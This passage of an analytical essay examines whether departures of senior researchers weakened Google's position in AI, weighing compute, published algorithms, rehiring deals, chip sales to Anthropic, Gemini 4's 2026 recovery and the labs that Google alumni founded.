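The study doesn't establish whether Google's methods were better or worse than its rivals'. The published coefficients imply that OpenAI got about 1.7 times as much out of a given amount of compute as Google did, but the figure for OpenAI is so uncertain that Google could have gotten more. The estimate for Google also pools its models over more than two years, so it can't show what happened when a particular researcher left or came back.

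Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, the kind on which Google later fell behind, because they had no data on how much extra computation these models do before they answer. When they added ten of them, scale remained the most important factor at the frontier but mattered somewhat less. For some large commercial models, they had to rely on an outsider's guesses about training, but scale was still the most important factor when they left those models out.

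Another reason for doubt is that Zhipu AI and MiniMax both had models ranked above Google's in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists five American developers, including DeepMind, that probably had the most compute in the world in 2025 and 2026, so the two Chinese laboratories almost certainly had less. Google had not yet released its largest model of the year, and benchmark rankings may overrate laboratories that tune their models to the tests. Even so, if compute were nearly enough by itself, Google should have ranked above both laboratories.

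How long an advantage in compute lasts depends partly on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a score has a ceiling, such as 100% of questions right, a developer whose compute grows more slowly will eventually catch up, but that the leader can stay ahead indefinitely on a measure with no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can finish. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so doubling compute removes only about 10% of the errors. Google would need a far larger compute advantage over OpenAI than it has now to protect a lead with chips alone.

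### Two ideas that Google published

A laboratory's know-how includes its algorithms, the methods it uses to turn compute and data into a model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which improvements in these methods mattered most between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The researchers also compared Transformers of several sizes with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text in order. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one.

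Extending these trends to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, they estimated the total gain in efficiency as

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against the length of its training text, and the 2.6 from everything else measured. Because these effects multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88% of the gain.

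Both came out of Google's laboratories, and rivals learned of both from published papers. The finding therefore weakens the idea that departing researchers took Google's most valuable discoveries with them. It also lets Google's defenders argue that compute protected its position, because the companies with the most compute gained the most from these ideas. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important new method may look ordinary in a small experiment, so a laboratory with few chips might never recognize its importance.

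But a factor of 352 is far larger than any compute advantage Google has had over OpenAI. If Google had kept the Transformer secret for several years, its rivals could not have made up the difference by renting more chips. And if a former Google researcher has an equally good idea at Anthropic, which has no obligation to publish it, Google won't be able to make up the difference with its chips either. Ideas this important are rare, so a company can lose many good researchers without losing the person who will have the next such idea, but it can't tell in advance who that will be.

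The estimate of 352 is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model of 2023, and a small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, although changes in the data may have improved efficiency considerably. Their analysis also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as using ten times more compute in the main training run.

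### Buying researchers back

Rehiring Noam Shazeer is Google's most expensive test of whether it can replace the people it loses. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for Character.ai's technology and some of its staff. That is an extraordinary sum for a hiring decision, but Alphabet's capital spending passed it every five days in the third quarter of 2026. If DeepMind ends up using about half of what one year's $200 billion in capital spending buys, Shazeer and his colleagues would have to increase the value Google gets from that half by less than 3% to earn back the price.

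Rehiring researchers could plausibly have preserved Google's position, since Gemini reached first place while Noam Shazeer, one of those rehired, was helping to lead it. But hundreds of other people worked on the models, and nobody outside the company can say which improvements came from him. Google also got whatever he had learned at Character.ai about making and running a popular chatbot, which he would not have known if he had stayed.

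Shazeer stayed for less than two years after Google rehired him, then moved to OpenAI. Kahn reports that Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.ai deal and presumes that any period he had to stay to collect the money was over. Google could use delayed payments to keep him, but in California it could not use a non-compete clause, so in effect it had hired him for a fixed term. Each renewal would also have been harder, because he would have had less reason to stay for money once he had made so much.

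A year after that deal, Google made another to hire people it had never employed. In July 2025 it paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, an AI coding startup, and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a small group of his staff. OpenAI had been trying to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, so the deal also kept the team from joining a rival. That November, Google launched Antigravity, its own tool for working with coding agents, alongside Gemini 3.

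Windsurf's people could build Google a coding product, but the product still depended on how well Gemini could write code. According to one DeepMind engineer, Google made its mistake over coding in the same summer as the deal. Google spent $2.4 billion on the deal but did not make coding a priority in training its models, and the new hires depended on others for that decision. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, judged that the deal had not achieved much.

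OpenAI hired Thibault Sottiaux, one of its leaders in coding, from Google without buying a startup. He left in July 2024 after nine years at Google and DeepMind. He helped lead OpenAI's first coding-agent team and now runs Codex, its coding product, according to Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis. He was far less famous than Shazeer when he left, which suggests that a company can fight to keep its best-known researchers and still lose the person it will most need two years later.

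Most people who return to Google do so through ordinary hiring. CNBC reported in December 2025 that, according to the company, about 20% of the AI software engineers it had hired that year were former employees. These engineers chose to return knowing the company from the inside, and they can start work quickly because they already understand its software. Those who have worked for a rival may also bring some of its know-how to Google.

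But the figure covers only people who joined Google and does not show how many of those who left have come back. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, so some of the returning employees may have been laid off rather than recruited by a competitor. The figure also does not separate senior researchers from the much larger number of engineers.

Rehiring is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Google can afford to rehire almost anyone, and for a while it probably got good value from Shazeer. But it has not shown that it can keep the people it rehires, or that money can make up for a bad decision about what to work on.

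### Profiting from other companies' models

A company can lose its lead in models and still earn a great deal from AI if it owns assets that every successful model needs, which Teece calls complementary assets. Google has gone further than most by investing in its competitors and supplying them with chips.

Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat, according to court filings reported by the New York Times in March 2025. The stake may have changed since, as both companies have made large deals. Google has also invested in Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop. According to Kan and colleagues, Dean, like David Silver with Ineffable Intelligence before him, left Google, raised billions from its venture capital arm and other investors, and spent the money on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Google lost both researchers but gained shares in their companies and revenue from their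 use of its cloud.

Its largest gains so far have come from Google Cloud. Revenue there grew by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 27% of Alphabet's total, up from about 12% a year before. Some of this comes from Gemini, but the cloud business also sells access to Anthropic's Claude. Kan and colleagues found that Google's platform for business AI had done better than Gemini's own sales to developers, largely because of models from other companies.

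They estimated that Gemini was bringing in about $12 billion a year in revenue in the second quarter. They expect other companies' AI to bring Google Cloud more than $73 billion a year by the end of 2027, with another $120 billion from selling TPUs. These forecasts come from a firm that sells its financial models to investors, and they could be far too high. Even at half those amounts, Google would earn several times as much from other companies' AI as it earned from Gemini in 2026.

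Google can benefit when a former employee does well at Anthropic, but only up to a point. If a customer drops Gemini for Claude, Google loses all of that customer's payment. In return, it earns a profit on whatever share Anthropic spends with Google, plus any gain in the value of its minority stake. It gets less if the customer goes to OpenAI, which has signed up to use Google's cloud but runs mainly on Nvidia chips supplied by other companies. Google also gives up control, since it can't tell Anthropic to put Claude in Google's phones or to design the next model around TPUs.

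Alphabet's investments can also lose money. It recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after a gain of $10.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The independent analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, blamed the loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". That is a fair comment on one quarter, but the shares that are meant to make up for Google's failures will rise and fall with the AI industry.

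### Chips for Anthropic or for DeepMind

Every chip that Google supplies to a competitor is one that its own researchers can't use. According to Kan and colleagues, Anthropic will directly buy more than 20% of the TPUs that Google ships from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. Anthropic already rents hundreds of thousands more, and both it and Meta have agreed to rent many more. Meta and SpaceX also rent out compute, but on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers. Google, however, has signed long contracts and in many cases sold the chips outright.

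SemiAnalysis sees this as a sign that Google's managers never fully believed in Gemini. It reported that the laboratory and the cloud business used to fight over compute, and that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won. When an interviewer asked Kurian why he sold compute to a company that competes with Gemini, he said it followed naturally from Google being a "platform company". He has also argued that TPUs should become general-purpose equipment for many kinds of customers, including the hedge fund Citadel and the US Department of Energy.

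Kurian's answer is better than SemiAnalysis allows. Anthropic could have bought compute elsewhere if Google had turned it away. At the end of 2025, it had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in Amazon's own chips at a single site in Indiana. Refusing the sale would have lost Google the profit and made Anthropic a less friendly competitor. The sales also help pay for new chip designs and factory output, which may lower the cost of the TPUs that DeepMind uses.

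Anthropic's TPU purchases leave fewer chips for Gemini if chipmakers are already producing as many as they can, but not if Google can order more to meet demand. In 2026 supply was evidently tight. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30%. Google was also renting capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rented machines may have been for cloud customers rather than DeepMind, but Google would not have needed them if it had chips to spare.

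Suppose that supply is fixed and Google had kept the 20% of TPUs that it is selling to Anthropic. If DeepMind gets 46% of the remaining 80%, it receives about 37% of the total. With Anthropic's chips it would have 57%, or roughly one and a half times as many new TPUs. By Mertens and colleagues' equation, a model trained with that much more compute would score about 82% instead of 80%. DeepMind could also run more experiments, which the equation doesn't include, and Anthropic would have had to find replacements in a tight market. Google would notice the difference, but it is too small to explain why its models fell as far behind as they did in mid-2026.

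Kan and colleagues also dismissed Gemini too early. In August 2026 they put the odds of Google ever having the best model again at zero, but less than three months later Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Intelligence Index. Google had kept supplying Anthropic throughout. Its chip sales may still hurt DeepMind in 2027, when more of the chips will have gone to customers and Google will have no right to reclaim them.

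## The 2026 departures and the release of Gemini 4

Between June and August 2026, Google lost three of the four people who had jointly led Gemini. Its best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index in early September, but another of its models ranked first in late October. This episode comes closer than any other to testing whether departures erode Google's lead or whether its compute, money and remaining staff are enough for it to recover. The low ranking fits the first argument, and the recovery fits the second. But Google was falling behind before any of the three resigned, and all of them had time to work on the model that ranked first.

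### Two resignations in June

Google's managers knew by April that they had a problem with AI coding tools. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported mounting concern that month, particularly at DeepMind. Co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall to move faster, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Google had been shifting researchers and compute toward coding since the start of the year. By April it also had a coding "strike team", with Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu directly involved, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

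*OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reported on June 18 that Shazeer was leaving for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began. John Jumper's move to Anthropic followed on June 19, according to *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

Jumper had recently been a core member of Google's AI coding team, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by 听雨 (2026) in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*. Google therefore lost someone working on its weakest area.

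The following Monday, June 22, Alphabet's shares fell as much as 7% during the day, Quartz (2026) reported. They closed about 5% lower, which cut the company's value by roughly $264 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. Other large technology companies did better that day, so a falling market can't fully explain the drop.

But $264 billion is almost 100 times what Google reportedly paid for the deal that brought Shazeer back in 2024, and investors can't have thought two people's work was worth that much. They may have taken the resignations as a sign that something was wrong with Google's models. They also had other news to react to, as Quartz mentions an interview the day before in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI as increasingly a commodity. Morningstar's *Alphabet*, a note to investors, called the fall a buying opportunity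 because Google still had its chips, cloud business and apps.

No famous researcher resigned on July 23, but Alphabet's shares fell further that day, by more than 7%, after the company raised its spending plans and reported negative free cash flow, according to Fortune (2026).

### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, at its developer conference in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, Nolan reported. Ten current and former employees told Bloomberg that the model had fallen short of Google's internal goals for coding, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing.

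The retraining failed shortly after Shazeer and Jumper announced they were leaving, and losing them may have made it harder to fix the model. But many people had expected the model to come out in May, before either of them resigned.

The delay is awkward for Google's defenders too. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* describes competition for compute inside Google as a bottleneck, despite the company's enormous stock of chips. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Shao, reported that several teams could test ideas at once on Google's small Flash models because modifying them took less compute than modifying the larger Pro models. Google also discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash.

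Google released four Flash models between May and early September. The last, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on September 2. On DeepSWE, a test of making requested changes to existing software, it passed about 74% of its runs, as did Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5. Gemini cost $2.36 per task and Opus cost $11.84. But 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on the Intelligence Index, and no other Google model ranked higher.

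Tenth place somewhat exaggerated how far Google had fallen. Google had released no model above the Flash class since February, so the index was comparing its small model with its rivals' large ones. Still, Google would presumably have released a better large model if it had one ready, so bad timing was not its only problem.

### The reorganisation of August 5

On August 5, Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Sundar Pichai. In the same announcement, Pichai said Jeff Dean was leaving to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, who had helped build Google's early search infrastructure.

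Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that the new company's website named two more founders: Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, who led Gemini with Dean. Shazeer, who also co-led Gemini, had left in June, so Kavukcuoglu was the only co-lead still at Google.

Google told Axios that the change of leadership and the departures weren't connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). But people familiar with Gemini's development told Reuters that the reorganisation was part of an effort to have the best model again. Google also moved some teams out of DeepMind and into the rest of the company.

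These changes may have affected Gemini separately from the resignations. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, argued that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other research. If Shipper was right, putting Kavukcuoglu in charge could have helped Gemini at the same time as Dean's exit hurt it. But the effect may have been small, because Kavukcuoglu was already one of Gemini's leads. In their memos, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a step up for him, and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with him and the other leads "for a while".

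### SemiAnalysis's forecast

On August 7, Kan and colleagues predicted in SemiAnalysis that Google would keep releasing models, but that "their odds of reaching SOTA again have dropped to zero". SOTA, or state of the art, means the best model available.

One reason they gave was that most of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning had recently left, as had Shazeer, Jumper and the founders of Discovery Loop. Another was that Google had promised a great deal of compute to Anthropic and other customers on long contracts. But they put the most weight on culture, arguing that Google's problem was that the company was bureaucratic, slow and "strategically timid", not Dean or Shazeer.

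They considered the argument that a recovery was possible because new leaders could start afresh, perhaps after hiring the staff of a promising startup, and that the old leaders had little chance of catching up anyway. They rejected it because Google had also acquired DeepMind for its talent, and they thought another such acquisition would end the same way.

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and the article repeatedly advertises its paid data. This gives the firm a reason to make striking predictions, though it doesn't make the forecast dishonest. A forecast of "zero" is much more memorable than one of "10%", but it is also much easier to refute, since a single success would disprove it.

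The forecasting company FutureSearch took a different view of the departures but made a similar mistake. Its *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026), written by a former Google employee, argued that people were overestimating the harm from losing talent. But it put Google about 12 months behind the frontier, and its middle estimate for the general release of Gemini 4 was June 2027. Google released the first Gemini 4 model to the public eight months earlier, on October 13, 2026. Even then, FutureSearch didn't expect a Gemini model to top the Intelligence Index until about November 2027, but one did so in less than two weeks.

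One forecaster thought the departures were a serious symptom, and the other thought the headlines exaggerated them. Both were far too pessimistic, so their errors are weak evidence of how much the departures mattered. More likely, both gave too much weight to a summer of missed deadlines.

### Gemini 4 on the Intelligence Index

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, three of which matter most here.

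| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Index version | Position | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | The one before version 5 | Level with GPT-6 Astra | Selected users |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | Version 5 | First | Selected users |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Version 5 | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Public |

Argon put Google back among the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis, while FutureSearch ranked Argon ninth among individual models. Both can be true because one laboratory can have several models near the top, but the model ranking gives a better idea of how many alternatives customers had.

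The scores for Argon and Carbon come from different versions of the index, because Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 the day before it ranked Carbon first. On the new version, Carbon beat Argon by nine points, which puts Argon at 50 rather than 53. Carbon had the best score on four of the nine tests, including those for scientific work and factual knowledge, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that it did not lead in coding or office work.

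Carbon lost its lead within three weeks, as Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored higher. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). FutureSearch rated Neon level with OpenAI's best model and three points behind Anthropic's.

By early December, Carbon was also available to paying developers and to subscribers on Google's most expensive plan, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). By then it was no longer the best model. Google had therefore regained first place only with a model that most people couldn't use. FutureSearch doesn't expect Google to top the index with a generally available model until about June 2027.

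The improvement in coding, where Google had struggled all year, is more impressive than the three weeks in first place. On Terminal-Bench, Argon scored 57%, up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November, Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58. A one-point difference is too small to make Google the leader, but Neon cost $6.86 per task, against $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable.

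### Employees' doubts about Argon

*Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that some Google employees told Bloomberg that Argon did well on benchmarks but disappointed in real use. It had trouble with some coding tasks, especially front-end design (the part of a website or app that people see), and it was so large that it might be expensive to run. Two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores in ways that make it less useful. Google said it was "inaccurate" to say that Argon underperformed at coding.

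Artificial Analysis's results support some of these complaints. On its test of office work, Argon met 65% of the graders' requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but was rated far lower for presentation than for analysis. It could therefore score well overall and still produce ugly web pages. Argon also wrote more than twice as much text per task as GPT-6 Astra and, at its standard price, cost about 1.2 times as much to use.

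Outsiders will find it harder to establish whether Google tuned Argon for the tests. Most of version 5 of the index uses private data, but a laboratory can still practise on similar tasks. The employees made their comments about Argon before Google released Carbon and Neon. Neon had the best presentation rating of any model on the office-work test. Google had either fixed the weakness or learned to do better on that test, and customers will learn which by using the model.

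### What Google's recovery refutes

SemiAnalysis's forecast was wrong by the measure it had used itself. Kan and colleagues cited Artificial Analysis's ranking to show that Gemini was in eighth or ninth place, so they can't easily dismiss that ranking when a Gemini model comes first. They had also told clients in July that Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both have better models than Google by the end of the year. In mid-November, Google ranked ahead of both.

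The recovery also counts against their more specific claim about reinforcement learning, which laboratories rely on to teach models to carry out long coding tasks. If Gemini had lost most of its best reinforcement learning researchers and couldn't replace them, coding should have been the last thing to improve, but it improved enormously within months. The departed specialists may have left good tools and unfinished work, but the people who stayed were evidently able to use them.

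Google did not need its most famous researchers in the building to produce a frontier model. Carbon ranked first 12 weeks after Dean left and about 19 weeks after Shazeer did.

People who think the departures eroded Google's lead can still argue that Google would have done better if the researchers had stayed, since nobody knows what Gemini 4 would have been like then. Google might have come first with a model the public could use, or held first place for longer. Its recovery from tenth place doesn't rule this out, especially since the departures didn't cause most of the fall.

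The episode gives the defenders only limited support. FutureSearch reported that Google was training Gemini 4 with its largest compute budget ever, which fits their view that compute matters most. But Google also owned more chips than any other company in the spring and summer, when its flagship model was failing. Google's late decision to put more researchers and compute into coding fits both the failure and the recovery better, since the work took months to show in its models.

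### How much of Gemini 4 the leavers built

Gemini 4 is a poor test of how Google performs without its former leaders because they probably helped design it. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* cites Reuters as reporting that pre-training, the long first stage of training, began on July 21. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Alphabet mentioned the run on its earnings call that month. Shazeer had left about a month before pre-training began, and Dean, Vinyals and Le left two weeks after it began.

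Engineers have to choose a model's design, its size and much of its training data before a run like this starts. Dean and Vinyals were still leading Gemini when Google made those choices, and Shazeer was there for much of the preparation.

Argon appeared 71 days after training reportedly began. FutureSearch had expected pre-training alone to take at least 100 days, followed by months of further training. Google may have built Argon from a partly trained version of the model, or from a run that began earlier. If the run began earlier, the researchers who left would have had an even larger part in Argon.

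The remaining staff did most of the later training, including reinforcement learning for coding. Gemini's progress in coding is good evidence that Google still had capable people for that stage, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the right design for the next generation.

The damage from a departure can also take a long time to appear. After eminent life scientists died, their coauthors' output took several years to fall noticeably. AI moves faster than biology, but more than ten months still passed between Gemini 3 Pro and the first Gemini 4 model. If the next generation takes as long, it will arrive around August 2027. It could be the first generation that Google designs from start to finish without Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals.

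Google may also have postponed some of the damage in other ways. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time and warned that people burn out when the crunch never ends. Google was also giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses. If those staff stay only until the bonuses are paid, 2027 could bring another round of resignations from people who helped rescue Gemini in 2026.

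In an analysis of 157 frontier model releases and 171 personnel moves, cited by FutureSearch, Mike Frantzen found that laboratories that lost more senior people went on to build better models than others of similar standing. This is apparently because rivals recruit from the most successful laboratories. A long list of departures is therefore a bad reason to predict decline. The departures may still do harm, since a strong laboratory could lose something with every resignation and stay ahead of the others.

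### Evidence to look for in 2027

The next generation of Gemini will be the most informative evidence. If the critics are right, it should arrive late or be clearly behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even if DeepMind has as much compute as those companies. If the defenders are right, it should arrive roughly on time and be close to the best models. A few weeks in first place would settle very little. A better measure would be the average gap over the year between the companies' best publicly available models, on both the Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

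The comparison will have to account for compute, because Google will be sending many more of its chips to Anthropic in 2027. If DeepMind's share shrinks and Gemini falls behind, the departures will look like the cause whether or not they were. Epoch AI's estimates of each laboratory's compute could help separate the effect of losing researchers from the effect of having less compute.

Comparing Google's AI teams could also help explain any decline. The people who left had worked on Gemini's basic design, on coding and on reinforcement learning. Google's video and robotics AI teams also depend on Google for chips and money. If Gemini loses ground in the leavers' specialities while those other teams keep up with their competitors, the loss of expertise becomes a more likely explanation than a shortage of compute. If all the teams fall behind together, a shortage of compute or poor management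 is more likely.

It will be harder to tell if OpenAI has learned anything from Shazeer. One possible clue is how often a model that lacks an answer makes one up instead of saying so. Artificial Analysis measured this hallucination rate at 11% for Carbon and 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If OpenAI suddenly closed that gap and Anthropic didn't, it would be reasonable to suspect that someone from Google had brought a method with them. That wouldn't be proof, because OpenAI could find its own solution, and Shazeer left before Google had finished Carbon.

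In August, FutureSearch's middle estimate was that one of DeepMind's fifteen or so most senior leaders would leave within six months, with a likely range of zero to three. Departures of experienced but less famous Gemini engineers may matter more. If many of these engineers leave and the next Gemini is still excellent, the critics' argument will be much weaker. If few leave and the next Gemini is poor, the loss of Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals will be a plausible cause, but so will another bad decision like the one about coding.

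## Whether the departures produced more frontier laboratories

Former Google researchers have helped found at least a dozen well-known AI companies, but most have never had one of the world's best models. A startup can raise a lot of money and do useful work without seriously competing with Gemini. The number of startups is therefore a poor guide to whether the departures increased the number of frontier laboratories.

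### What counts as a frontier contender

A frontier contender is a laboratory that has trained its own model to be no more than four months behind the best publicly available one. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but a smaller gap may be partly measurement error, because the frontier advances by almost five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in four months and a single score can be off by about that much.

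*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures such gaps in days. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, to find when a public closed model first matched each open one. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Moonshot is therefore a contender and Amazon is not, though a six-month cutoff would include Amazon and a three-month cutoff would narrowly exclude Moonshot.

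A gap measured this way grows by a day for every day a laboratory releases nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Moonshot had a working model by October 28, when Artificial Analysis listed a score for it. But Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier, with models they kept private.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google qualify as frontier laboratories in late 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, are borderline. On a test of office work in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678, Meta's Muse Wonder 1659, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 1638 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 1609, according to Artificial Analysis. These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins, so Kimi's 69-point lead over Carbon means that it should win about 60% of direct comparisons.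 That is a modest advantage on one kind of work, and Google ranked ahead of both Meta and SpaceXAI overall by mid-November.

Google may have failed the four-month test in the summer of 2026, when FutureSearch estimated that it was about a year behind. A laboratory can drop out of contention and return with its next release, so a count of contenders in any one month may not hold for long.

### The laboratories that Google's alumni founded

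A laboratory should count as a product of the departures only if it would probably not have reached the frontier by the end of 2026 had the staff who left Google stayed there and Google still published the same papers. Showing that they were useful to the laboratory is not enough, since a founder who couldn't hire one good researcher would have hired another.

The rule should also consider only a laboratory's founders and the people who led its research until it reached the frontier. Counting every former Google employee would be less fair, because nearly every large American laboratory employs at least one, and most would struggle if all of them left at once.

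| Laboratory | Link to Google | Money or compute | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, came from Google Brain | About 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | Contender |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Chris Olah had worked at Brain | About 1.2 million H100 equivalents | Contender, with the best public model |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Seven of the eleven people who founded it with Elon Musk came from Google or DeepMind | About 0.6 million H100 equivalents | Borderline |
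| Mistral | Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind | Raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | Its open-weight models rank below Moonshot's |
| Cohere | Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst had worked at Brain | Raised $500 million in August 2025 | Sells AI to businesses; not a contender |
| Character.AI | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built LaMDA | Raised $150 million in March 2023 | Left the frontier race in 2024 |
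| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan came from DeepMind | Raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 | Left the race in 2024 |
| Adept | Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar and David Luan had worked at Google | Raised $350 million in March 2023 | Left the race in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever again, after leaving OpenAI | Raised $2 billion in April 2025 | Not a contender on any public ranking |
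| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou came from DeepMind | Raised $2 billion in October 2025 | Behind Amazon among American open-weight developers |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver came from DeepMind | Raised $1.1 billion in its first round | Too new to judge |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers | Raised $1.2 billion in its first round | Too new to judge |

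Only two of the twelve, OpenAI and Anthropic, are clearly contenders, and a third might be. The claim that the departures created new frontier laboratories therefore rests mostly on those two.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

There is a good case for counting OpenAI as a product of the departures. Musk, who co-founded it with Sutskever, said in 2023 that recruiting him was the "linchpin" of its success. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 supports the broader claim that other former Google researchers also contributed to that success. Tom Brown, its first author, and Sutskever and Amodei, its last two, had all worked at Google Brain. The first author is usually the person who did the most work, and the last authors are usually those who directed it.

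The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT, had come from a small startup, and Jared Kaplan, whose research suggested that much larger models would keep improving, was a physics professor. OpenAI's founders had money and a clear purpose before Sutskever agreed to join. Without Sutskever and Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built language models, because Radford was already working on them. But it might not have committed so much of its compute to making them bigger, which is what put it ahead.

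OpenAI probably counts as a frontier laboratory that the departures produced, though only narrowly. It gained largely Sutskever's judgement, much of which he had before he joined Google, so its success isn't evidence that Google's secrets were decisive. He had helped to start the boom in neural networks at the University of Toronto in 2012, before Google hired him by buying the small company he had formed with two colleagues there.

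Anthropic would not exist in its present form without Amodei, so it strictly meets the rule too. But he spent only about a year at Google. Before joining Brain, he worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where he says he first noticed how reliably neural networks improve with scale. He and his co-founders then learned to train very large language models at OpenAI. Anthropic is more obviously a product of departures from OpenAI, and its link to Google comes mainly from a few people who had worked at both Google and OpenAI.

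Treating OpenAI and Anthropic as independent cases would be double counting. If OpenAI had failed, Amodei's team would have had no GPT-3 to build and no reason to leave. Anthropic also needed a great deal of capital to reach the frontier, and some of it came from Google, which still owned 14% of the company in early 2025.

Sutskever, Amodei, Brown and Olah had all left Google by the end of 2018, before most of the Transformer's inventors did. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reached the frontier by early 2024. The most publicized resignations since then may have helped the two companies improve, but they can't have created either one.

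xAI is the most difficult case. In July 2025, two years after its launch, its Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index. A company founded largely by former Google staff had gone from nothing to the frontier remarkably quickly. But by 2023 OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also employed people who knew how to train large models, and Musk could afford to hire them. He also built one of the world's largest AI data centres in a matter of months. At least six of the eleven people who founded the company with him had left by the end of February 2026, and it still produced a competitive model that autumn. It probably would have come close to the frontier without Google's alumni, perhaps a year later.

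### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Within five months in 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of three of the alumni startups, which brought some of the alumni back to large companies.

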